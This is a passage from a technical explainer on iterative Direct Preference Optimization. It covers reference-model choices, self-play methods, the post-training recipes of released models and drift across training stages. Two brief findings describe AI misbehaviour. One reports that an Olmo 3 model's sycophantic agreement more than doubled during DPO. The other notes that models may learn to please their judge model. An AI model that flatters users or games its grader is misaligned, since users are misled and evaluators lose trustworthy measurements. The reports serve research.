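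Resets failed in one test on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that copying the policy into the reference at regular intervals could leave the model unable to produce plausible images. According to the paper, each update speeds up the movement away from the pretrained model, and once the reference can no longer generate good images, it cannot regularise the policy. The paper proposes updating the reference but limiting how far it can move from the pretrained model.

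## Repeated rounds with preference data from the latest model

Preference data goes out of date as training changes the model. Many developers therefore run DPO in rounds and collect new pairs from the latest model before each round. They often reset the reference at the same time, so a gain over several rounds may come from the new data, the new reference or the extra training. Only a few experiments help separate these causes.

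### One round, step by step

A round begins with the current model and a set of prompts. The developer

1. samples several answers to each prompt from the current model;
2. scores them with a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks the final answer;
3. pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, and drops prompts whose answers all have the same score;
4. trains the current model on these pairs with DPO;
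5. chooses the reference for the next round, usually either the newly trained model or the original one.

Rounds vary in size. In online DPO, the program samples and labels new pairs for every training step. Other methods collect tens of thousands of pairs before training on them. The size of a round may not matter much. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues in which updating the sampling model only every few steps worked about as well as updating it at every step. Both did far better than training on a fixed dataset.

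### Why fresh pairs help

*SAIL* (2026), which studies image generators, notes that fixed preference pairs resemble the model's output less and less as the model changes during training. It therefore treats feedback on the current model's own samples as the natural remedy.

In the earlier example with three possible answers, the pairs left out the third answer, and the trained policy gave it 96% of its probability. If the developer draws 30 new answers from that policy, there is a 71% chance that they include at least one of the other two. With only eight samples, the chance falls to 28%. If an alternative does appear, the judge can compare it with the third answer, and if the judge prefers the alternative, DPO will lower the third answer's probability relative to it. Fresh data can correct such a shift only if the model still produces the alternatives often enough for them to appear in the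 samples.

Coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online training. Tsai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, which found that neither coverage nor data quality alone explained this advantage and suggested that on-policy sampling itself contributes to it.

### The first experiments

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written conversations and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A separate, fixed model supplied new prompts. In each round, the model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair.

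The paper counts three iterations, but the first is the SFT stage, so only two used DPO, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after SFT, 15.4% after the first DPO round and 20.4% after the second. The model's judgements also agreed slightly more with human rankings, rising from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, which matters because each round's labels come from the previous round's model. Part of the gain in win rate may come from answer length, which more than doubled. Over the same two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a test of science questions.

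In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) replaced the judge with a check of the final answer. Starting from the chat version of Llama 2 70B, they sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Their loss was DPO with β = 0.1 plus a likelihood term on the correct solution. In each round, they used the previous round's model as both the starting checkpoint and the reference.

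| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| Gain (points) | – | 17.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The last gain is well within sampling error on a test of 1,319 questions. To check whether the rounds did more than supply extra data, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round. Accuracy rose to only 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds of normal size. The second round sampled from a better model, but it also used a new reference and added further training, so the control doesn't show which of these caused the higher accuracy.

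Yuan, Pang and colleagues started each round from the previous model, but the main text of their paper does not specify the DPO reference. It was probably the previous model too, because a later paper by Pang and colleagues, several of whom worked on both, lists three differences between the two methods, and the reference is not among them. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applied the same sequence to mathematics, with the model judging individual reasoning steps.

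*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the separate rounds. At each training step, the program samples two answers from the current policy, uses another language model to pick the better one, and updates the policy with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. The reference stays fixed throughout, as Tsai and colleagues note when comparing the method with their own. Fresh data can still help without a change of reference. Guo and colleagues report that human raters preferred the resulting models to ones trained with the same losses on fixed data, and to ones trained with RLHF.

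### Fixed and updated references compared

Xiong, Shi and colleagues compared the two choices of reference in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), with new data in every round for both. Their models solve mathematics problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading its output. The method, M-DPO, excludes the interpreter's output from the loss because the model did not write it. The researchers split 60,000 prompts into three sets, one for each round, and sampled 30 solutions to each prompt. Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. The table gives accuracy for Gemma-1.1-it-7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark.

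| Training | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| One round | 0.1 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Three rounds, fixed reference | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Three rounds, updated reference | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Three rounds, updated reference | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Three rounds, updated reference | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

At β = 0.1, updating the reference raised scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. The standard errors of these differences are about 1.5 points and 1 point, so the gains are unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test questions.

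Both methods use the SFT model as the reference in the first round, so they are identical up to that point. With a fixed reference, two more rounds of fresh data then brought no visible improvement, and the final score was lower than after one round, though only by about one standard error. This agrees with the algebra for repeated stages, in which rounds with the same reward and a fixed reference all have the same optimum. New data can bring the model closer to that optimum but not beyond it.

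Xiong and colleagues likewise attribute the gap to the fixed reference, which continues to constrain the model. They suspect that removing this constraint suits mathematics because the reward is accurate and only a small share of possible answers are correct.

A fairer test would have tried a fixed reference at several values of β. If every round reaches its optimum, three rounds at β = 0.1 have an effective β of 0.033, so the updated model had a weaker anchor to the original than the fixed run did. But three updated rounds at β = 0.5 have an effective β of 0.17, a stronger anchor than the fixed run's 0.1, and they still scored 2.9 and 1.7 points higher. A weaker anchor at the optimum therefore can't explain all of the improvement. These effective values are only a rough guide, because the best checkpoint in a round typically came after just 150 to 600 steps.

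These results come from one model and one kind of task. Xiong and colleagues expect a fixed reference to limit forgetting on other tasks, but their benchmarks contain only mathematics, so the results would not show this benefit. They also mention earlier work in which chat models kept improving over several rounds with a fixed reference.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) tried a third option for image generation in *SePPO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, saved a checkpoint every 30 updates, and compared three references: the initial model, the latest checkpoint, and a checkpoint drawn at random from all earlier ones. With the initial model, quality improved at first and then declined. The latest checkpoint gave better results but made training unstable. Random checkpoints gave about equally good results, and training was more stable.

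In theory, too, the random draw is a compromise between the other two. If each of seven rounds reached its optimum for the same reward, that reward would count seven times in the final model when the reference is always the latest checkpoint, and once when it is always the initial model. With random draws, it would count 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6, times on average.

But the decline in this experiment could come from either the reference in the loss or the rejected images. In *SePPO*, the checkpoint used as the reference also generates the rejected images, while the preferred images come from an existing dataset. Choosing the initial model therefore means training with both an old reference and old rejected images.

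Guo and colleagues improved results with fresh data and a fixed reference. Kim and colleagues, in their random-split test of sDPO, gained nothing from a fresh reference with old data. In the mathematics experiment, a fresh reference helped when the data was also fresh. One reading is that the two work together, since resetting the reference allows larger changes and new samples make it possible to check whether those changes were good. This reading relies on comparing different experiments, because none of them tests all four combinations of old or fresh data with a fixed or fresh reference on the same task.

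### Self-play methods

In some algorithms, updating the reference model is part of the method. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the chosen answer is always the human-written one from the SFT dataset, and the rejected answer comes from the previous version of the model, which also serves as the reference. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit that includes SPIN, explains that the loss is identical to DPO's. The reference stays frozen during each round and takes on the trained model's weights at the end.

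A short derivation shows where this process leads. At the start of a round, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the average gradient of the loss is

−(β/2) · [average of ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) over human answers − average of ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) over the model's own answers]

The second average is zero because a model's probabilities sum to one. The first step of each round therefore points in the same direction as SFT on the human answers. The two methods diverge only as the policy moves away from the model that wrote the rejected answers. When the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, both gradients are zero and SPIN stops changing the model.

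For this reason, Yuan, Pang and colleagues object that human performance limits the method. Until it reaches that limit, the method can get more out of existing data. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN and tested it starting from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint. After the first round, the model did about as well as one trained using DPO with 62,000 new preference pairs. After the second, it did better on most of the test datasets.

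The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Other self-play methods address this weakness by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) defines an answer's reward in each round as its probability of beating an answer from the current model π_t. With that model as the reference, the exact update is the usual one, π_t · exp(r_t/β) after normalising. Tsai and colleagues summarise what its developers proved. First, each exact round improves on the last:

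P(π_(t+1) beats π_t) ≥ 1/2 + β · KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)

This follows because π_(t+1) maximises its win rate minus β times the KL divergence. π_t itself would score exactly 1/2, so the maximum can't be lower. The second result is that the average of all the models, meaning a policy that picks one at random for each answer, converges to the Nash equilibrium.

The last model on its own may not converge. Suppose that in the cycle each preferred answer wins every time, and a model starts with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% for A, B and C. After five exact rounds at β = 0.2, it gives B a probability of 83%, even though A always beats B. Each round shifts probability towards the answers that most often beat the latest model's answers, so the favoured answer keeps changing. Developers normally release one checkpoint rather than a mixture, so the guarantee doesn't cover what they deploy.

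The practical version of the algorithm is close to ordinary iterative DPO. It adds an answer from a stronger teacher model to the current model's samples, has an annotator score them all, and keeps only pairs with a large difference in score. It then runs DPO with the current model as the reference. Tsai and colleagues point out that the guarantees do not carry over to this version, which uses finite samples, filtered pairs and reused data.

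Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) uses a different loss. It pulls the log-ratio of each answer towards a target:

log[π_θ(y | x)/π_t(y | x)] → [P(y beats π_t) − 1/2]/β

At β = 0.1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target of +3 nats, and one that wins 20% has a target of −3. All targets within a round lie between −5 and +5 nats. Because each answer has its own target, this loss, unlike DPO's, changes if both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the average policy approaches the Nash equilibrium, but here too the proof does not cover the last model.

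The targets are only as accurate as the estimated win rates. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the gap between the win rate and one half is uncalibrated, and adjusts it based on how similar the paired answers are in meaning.

### When further rounds stop helping

Tsai and colleagues give the most detailed recent evidence on later rounds of Direct Nash Optimization, though their experiments date from 2024. They trained two models for three rounds and reset the reference model in every round. Each round used a new third of the UltraFeedback prompts, with either GPT-4o or a larger open-weight model as the annotator. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

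| Model in training | Annotator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7% | 37.4% | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large | 6.8% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

With GPT-4o as annotator, Llama and Mistral were both still improving in the third round. With the open-weight annotators, Llama stopped improving after two rounds and Mistral after one. Better labels may therefore allow improvement over more rounds, but GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, and a model trained on its ratings may simply have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. When its answers were compared with those of an older version of GPT-4, the Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's ratings also stopped improving after two rounds. No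 run was repeated, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

Reusing prompts may also cause a stall. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran three rounds on a fixed set of prompts. Both its own method and a baseline in which the model judged its own answers got worse in the third round. With a Llama 3 8B model, the baseline's two AlpacaEval 2 scores fell from 21.8 to 16.9 and from 22.4 to 19.8. The paper suggests using new prompts in each round. The mathematics results are consistent with this. Pang and colleagues reused their prompts and saw smaller gains each time, while Xiong and colleagues used new ones and gained 1.0 point on GSM8K in the second round and 1.4 in the third. But new prompts did not prevent the stalls with open-weight annotators.

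As the model improves, it also becomes harder to collect useful pairs, which need both a correct and an incorrect solution. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 21% chance of producing no incorrect solution in 30 samples, and at a 99% success rate the chance is 74%. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for their last two rounds, hoping to get enough incorrect solutions. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the share of correct solutions rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, and the variety of solutions fell quickly.

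Several of their results suggest that losing variety early makes later rounds less useful. A β of 0.01 gave the largest gain in the first round but smaller gains afterwards, and a lower final score than β = 0.1. Drawing all 30 solutions from the latest model, instead of taking 10 of them from the previous one, lowered the final MATH score from 51.2% to 49.5%, with no improvement in the third round.

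Tsai and colleagues found something similar when they reused older pairs. Their standard procedure adds up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before. In a run without this reuse, the final win rate was at least 6 points lower. Unlike the standard run, that run started from an SFT checkpoint, but another run that started from an SFT checkpoint and reused old pairs had no such loss.

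The likelihood term from Pang and colleagues has mixed effects over several rounds. In their first round, it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1%. Xiong and colleagues found that it raised the GSM8K score after one round from 57.8% to 61.0% for a model with only 100 steps of SFT. With a fully fine-tuned model, however, it lowered the final score from 83.9% to 81.7%, and the best checkpoint came from the second round instead of the third. They attribute this to the term further favouring solutions that the model already gives, which narrows the range of samples for the next round.

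Repeated rounds can narrow the distribution even when the only reward is the model's own confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model, which also serves as the reference. Putting this reward into the exact update gives

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · exp(log π_t/β) = π_t^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and normalises them. If a model starts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three answers, the first answer's probability rises to 66%, 87% and 98% over three rounds. This helps if the most probable answer is usually right, but the training uses no outside information, so a wrong answer that starts out most probable gains probability just as fast. A fixed reference could stop this growth. At β = 2, it would keep the power applied to the original probabilities from exceeding 2, whereas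 resetting it to the latest model multiplies that power by 1.5 each round.

An external checker adds information, but the gains in the mathematics experiments still came mainly from using existing abilities more reliably. Xiong and colleagues let their models attempt each problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Preference training helped when the models had few attempts, but with more than 16, the SFT model solved about as many problems as the models trained with M-DPO.

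## How released models use DPO among their training stages

Developers of open models first ran DPO as the last stage of training. From 2024, several ran it between SFT and reinforcement learning. Those stages also change the model, so β in the DPO loss controls only part of the total change.

### DPO as the last stage

When DPO appeared in May 2023, most open chat models had gone through SFT only. Lambert credits two models from that autumn, Zephyr and Tulu 2, with starting a wave of open research on post-training.

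Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which has four models' answers to each prompt. They used the answer GPT-4 rated highest as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, which kept the pairs varied and made the task harder. The SFT model was both the starting checkpoint and the reference, with β = 0.1. The model didn't have to generate any text during training, and a typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

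With one pass through the data in each stage, SFT alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and SFT followed by DPO scored 7.00. A second SFT stage on the chosen answers lowered the score to 6.19, so DPO's gain came from comparing answers, not just from seeing good ones. On the original AlpacaEval, DPO added only 0.4 points, which is within sampling error. DPO without SFT scored 4.76 on MT-Bench. That model never learned the chat format and filled its answers with the markers that separate speakers.

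After one pass of DPO, the model already ranked almost every training pair correctly, which Tunstall and colleagues took as a sign of strong overfitting. Further training still helped, and the released model scored 7.34 after three passes. But if SFT had lasted more than one pass, longer DPO training made the model worse.

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied DPO to Tulu 2, a family of fine-tuned Llama 2 models. The 70-billion-parameter version was the largest DPO-trained model at the time. Tulu 2 also used β = 0.1, although in later tests the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models performed better with a smaller β, which keeps the trained model less close to the reference model.

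### Six rounds in Llama 3

Meta used DPO repeatedly to train Llama 3, released in July 2024. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes six rounds of training. In each round, the developers trained a reward model, sampled several answers to each prompt, and kept the answers that the reward model scored highest, a step called rejection sampling. They then fine-tuned the model on those answers and ran DPO. The best models from one round seeded the next. The recipe had no online reinforcement learning, so the reward model only filtered answers.

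An SFT stage therefore came between each DPO stage and the next. The composition formula for consecutive DPO stages doesn't cover this case, because SFT moves the model too and has no β. A short calculation shows how far. If a model learns to reproduce exactly the best of K answers from an earlier model, and no two answers tie, its KL divergence from that earlier model is

log K − (K − 1)/K

For K = 10, this is 1.4 nats. If DPO then takes the new SFT model as its reference, the DPO loss does not include these 1.4 nats, and measuring the total drift would require a comparison with a fixed early checkpoint.

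### DPO before reinforcement learning

Tulu 3, released in November 2024, used a simpler order: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether each answer is correct. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps this order for both its Think models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and its Instruct models, which answer directly. The Instruct models start SFT from the Think SFT model, then go through their own DPO and RLVR stages.

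For the Think models, the Olmo developers used DPO for a new purpose, to improve reasoning after imitation had stopped helping. Most developers of reasoning models had skipped preference training because they associated it with making answers more agreeable. When the Olmo developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter development model further on answers from the stronger Qwen3 32B, its average on ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They then built preference pairs with Qwen3 32B's answers as the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B's answers as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9.

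Zephyr showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, and the DPO gradient suggests why. The gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so its effects on features that both answers share largely cancel. The model therefore learns mainly from the difference between the answers, which can favour better reasoning even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes. The developers call this approach "delta learning".

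The Instruct data also needed large differences between chosen and rejected answers. The developers first tried a newer GPT judge and a stronger pool of models to write the answers, but this gave worse results than the preference data from the previous Olmo generation. They suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast. They then included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one, whereas Zephyr had picked it at random. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the final mix had 125,000 of these pairs and 125,000 Qwen pairs. Another 10,000 prompts covered longer conversations. To discourage long-winded answers, the developers limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

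Earlier work on image-and-text models argued that easy rejected answers lower the probability of good ones. The success of delta learning shows that such answers can still be useful, but the Olmo developers found that adding more pairs did not always help. They tuned the dataset size and stopped training early.

The table summarises the recipes. A dash marks a setting missing from the short accounts used to compile the table, though the developers may have published it elsewhere. "DPO" in the loss column can include variants, such as one that divides by answer length.

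| Model | Starting checkpoint | Reference | β | Loss | Origin of the pairs | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | SFT model | Same SFT model | 0.1 | Standard DPO | Four models' answers, with ratings from GPT-4 | None |
| Tulu 2 | SFT model | – | 0.1 | DPO | – | None |
| Llama 3 | SFT model of the same round | – | – | DPO | – | Next round, up to six |
| Tulu 3 | SFT model | – | – | DPO | Answers from a varied pool of models, with a language model as judge | RLVR |
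| Olmo 3 Think | Think SFT model | – | – | DPO | Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | RLVR without a KL penalty |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Instruct SFT model | – | 5 in an outside run | DPO | Qwen3 pairs, GPT-judged pairs and longer conversations | RLVR without a KL penalty |

The outside run comes from a study of methods for detecting training data. *WildTrace* (2026) trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct SFT model for one pass over the public DPO pairs. Its β of 5 is fifty times Zephyr's, but the effect of that value depends on the loss. In ordinary DPO, a relative margin of only 0.6 nats over the whole answer would give a 95% implicit preference at β = 5. If the loss divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, two 200-token answers would need a relative margin of 118 nats to reach the same preference, or about 0.29 nats for each of their 400 tokens.

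Length matters even more for reasoning models, whose answers can run to 10,000 tokens. With ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, an average change of only 0.0015 nats per token would produce a 95% preference between two such answers, and the pair would then have lost most of its weight. With division by length and β = 5, the required change is 0.29 nats per token at any length. A developer who copies a published β therefore also needs to know the loss and the typical length of the answers.

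### Default references and adapters

If a developer doesn't specify a reference model, Hugging Face's trainer uses the model as it was before DPO. When training updates all the weights, this requires either a second copy of the model or precomputed reference log-probabilities.

Many smaller projects save memory by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the main weights stay frozen. In the common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the model uses the weights

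W + BA

where W is a frozen matrix and B and A are much smaller matrices that training can change. Switching off the adapter gives W again, so a program can compute the reference's log-probabilities without storing a second model. This shortcut gives the intended reference only if W already contains everything from the earlier stages.

Suppose a developer runs SFT by training an adapter, B₁A₁, on top of the pretrained weights W. If the developer merges the adapter before DPO, the frozen weights become W + B₁A₁. DPO then trains a new adapter whose product starts at zero, and switching that adapter off gives the SFT model. If the developer skips the merge and keeps training the old adapter, switching it off gives the pretrained model, so DPO measures every margin against a model that was never trained to follow the chat format.

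If the developer makes the same mistake after an earlier DPO stage, the original model becomes the reference, so the new run can erase what the model learned in that stage. The developer can avoid this by merging the adapter, loading a separate copy of the previous model as the reference, or keeping a frozen copy of the old adapter and switching between the two adapters.

Libraries and their versions can treat an existing adapter differently, so the reference is worth checking directly. Before the first update, the implicit reward of every answer should be zero, apart from small effects of numerical precision or random dropout. An average loss of 0.693 is a weaker test, because a policy that differs from the reference can produce the same average. At β = 0.1, for example, two pairs with relative margins of +20 and −9.25 nats have an average loss of 0.693.

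### The hand-over to reinforcement learning

If a reinforcement learning stage after DPO uses a KL penalty, the developer has to choose a reference model for it, and the choice matters in the same way as it does between DPO stages. In the earlier example with polite and correct answers, suppose DPO teaches politeness and reinforcement learning then rewards only correctness. At the optimum, the politeness remains if the reference is the DPO model and is lost if it is the SFT model. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, polite or not, so how much politeness remains depends on the starting checkpoint and the course of training.

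Recent recipes have moved towards dropping the KL penalty. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a KL coefficient of 0.1 for the reinforcement learning stage of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. For the next generation, the Olmo 3 developers removed the penalty to allow larger changes to the model, and report that this caused neither overoptimisation nor unstable training.

Their algorithm still limits individual updates. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO also clips the update when a token's probability has moved too far from its value under the policy that generated the answer. But that policy is a recent version of the model, so the limit moves as the model trains. Clipping therefore limits how fast the model changes but doesn't keep it near the DPO checkpoint.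 Frequent reference resets have a similar effect in DPO.

Reinforcement learning starts from the DPO model's weights. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the developers also used the DPO model to select problems for this stage. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and removed problems that the model solved at least six times. For the Instruct models, they ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but seemed better in informal conversations. They then chose between the resulting models using average scores, answer length and further informal tests.

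*Olmo 3* includes a direct test of whether DPO is worth running before reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding RLVR instead raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO followed by RLVR raised it to 74.1. Running DPO before RLVR therefore scored 2.2 points higher than RLVR alone. The paper's figures for each benchmark's variability imply an evaluation error of roughly 0.2 points in these averages, much smaller than that difference. But the developers ran each combination only once, and the combination with both stages had more training in total.

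DPO also raised the model's chance of solving competition problems within 32 attempts, even though its answers had become less varied. In Xiong and colleagues' multi-round mathematics experiments, preference training brought little benefit beyond 16 attempts. The results may differ because their pairs came from the model being trained, while the Olmo pairs came from other models, one of them much stronger, and could introduce new ways of solving problems.

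A later training stage can raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Olmo 3.1 Instruct, with 32 billion parameters, solved 8.2% of problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 42.2% to 69.7% with DPO, then fell to 59.8% after reinforcement learning.

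The 32-billion-parameter Think model had the same kind of reversal, which grew with longer training. Its win rate rose from 69.1% after SFT to 78.6% after DPO, then fell to 74.2% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and to 69.1% after 2,300 steps. Between 750 and 2,300 steps, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. A KL penalty towards the DPO model might have preserved more of the chat gain, perhaps with smaller gains on some other tests, but there is no way to tell from these scores alone.

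Standard benchmarks can also miss side effects of DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled during DPO. Reinforcement learning did not remove the effect. DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than DPO on the Qwen pairs alone, so the way developers build the pairs also affects behaviour they are not trying to change.

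### Specialists and distillation in 2026

According to Lambert and Timbers, training recipes changed more between mid-2025 and mid-2026 than in the previous three years. Large-scale reinforcement learning had become the main stage, but training on mathematics, programming and tool use in one run eventually improved some abilities at the expense of others. Several developers now train a separate model for each area and then combine them into one.

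The most common way to combine specialist models is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer first trains each specialist with SFT and reinforcement learning. A general model, the student, then writes its own answers to prompts from every specialist's area. At each token, training reduces the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the relevant specialist's. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced the method in January 2026 with about six specialists. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra later each used more than ten.

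This is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty, with the specialist in place of the reference and no separate reward. The derivation of DPO rewrites the penalised objective as minimising this divergence between the model and the optimal policy π*. If a specialist had reached π* for its own reward, copying it would give the student the same target as training directly on that reward with the specialist's reference, so the student would also inherit the pull towards that reference.

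Training specialists in parallel could also limit how much errors build up. In the earlier example of a judge that overrated long answers, three successive stages multiplied the odds of long answers by 20. Three specialists trained separately from the same original model would each multiply them by only 2.7 in their own areas, and so would a student that copied them exactly. But what a student learns in one area can affect the others, because the student uses the same weights for all of them. Nemotron 3 Ultra also runs two rounds of distillation, with new teachers in the second, so biases could still build up from one round to the next.

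Mixing areas in one run isn't always harmful, though. The Olmo 3 developers found that a mixture lowered the training reward in each area but gave similar or better benchmark results, apparently because it reduced overoptimisation. Chat quality also fell when they trained on precise instructions alone, and the mixture prevented this.

Other 2026 recipes combine abilities differently. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trains three specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tunes one model on their written reasoning, and finishes with more reinforcement learning. GLM-5 goes through separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, with distillation between stages. Kimi K2.5 goes through text-only SFT, then joint reinforcement learning on text and images.

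Lambert and Timbers list no DPO stage for any of these six releases from 2026. The most recent recipe in their survey that includes one is Olmo 3, from December 2025. However, their summaries are brief, and they note that MiMo's specialists came from older styles of post-training, which could include preference training. Some specialists may therefore still be trained with DPO even where the final model has no separate DPO stage.

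## Sources of drift across stages

Every preference stage can change a model in ways its developers did not intend, and later stages build on the changed model. Researchers have studied five kinds of drift: inherited label errors, longer answers, stronger traits, lost abilities and reduced variety. All five can occur with a fixed reference. Resetting the reference removes a limit on how far errors, length and loss of variety can build up. The main experiment on traits does not separate the effect of a reset from that of continued training. A reset can, however, reduce the loss of abilities by protecting what the previous stage taught.

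### Label errors that the next reference inherits

Suppose the better answer in a pair would win 90% of comparisons, but one label in ten is flipped at random. The better answer then wins 82% of the recorded comparisons, and at β = 0.1 the best relative margin falls from 22 nats to 15. Random mistakes at this rate weaken the preference but don't reverse it. Three stages, each solved exactly and with the reference reset between them, would still add up to 45 nats in the right direction.

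Real training is more vulnerable because the margin on a single mislabelled pair can keep growing, and resetting the reference model then makes that mistaken margin the new zero point.

Fu and Xue tested the effect over three rounds. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 chosen answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then ran DPO on 12,000 pairs with β = 0.1. After each round, the latest model wrote new answers and a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked those answers. Fu and Xue then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The last column shows their method, TPMM-DPO, which uses a weighted average of all the models so far as the reference.

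| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With correct labels, ordinary resets kept improving the model. With 10% wrong labels, the win rate peaked in the second round and then fell by 1.8 points. That fall could be chance, since with only 1,000 test prompts the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about two points. The drop on prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback, is less likely to be chance, since the win rate there fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. With 70% wrong labels, the win rate declined steadily, as expected from the algebra, because most labels favour the worse answer and every stage adds to the same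 mistake.

A reset doesn't make wrong labels more influential within a stage. If a policy has moved 10 nats towards the better answer on every pair, the original model is still the reference and β = 0.1, then correctly labelled pairs have a weight of 0.27 and wrongly labelled ones 0.73. When 10% of the labels are wrong, the wrongly labelled pairs supply 23% of the total weight. After a reset, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the wrongly labelled pairs supply 10%.

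TPMM-DPO learns each model's weight in the average by training the merged model to rank preference pairs correctly. An entropy term keeps the average from relying on a single model. In the third round, the method beat ordinary resets by 8.7 points with 10% wrong labels, but it also won by 6.9 points when all the labels were correct, so most of its benefit probably has little to do with label noise. The headline score comes from the best of six settings for the entropy term, apparently chosen using the same win rate.

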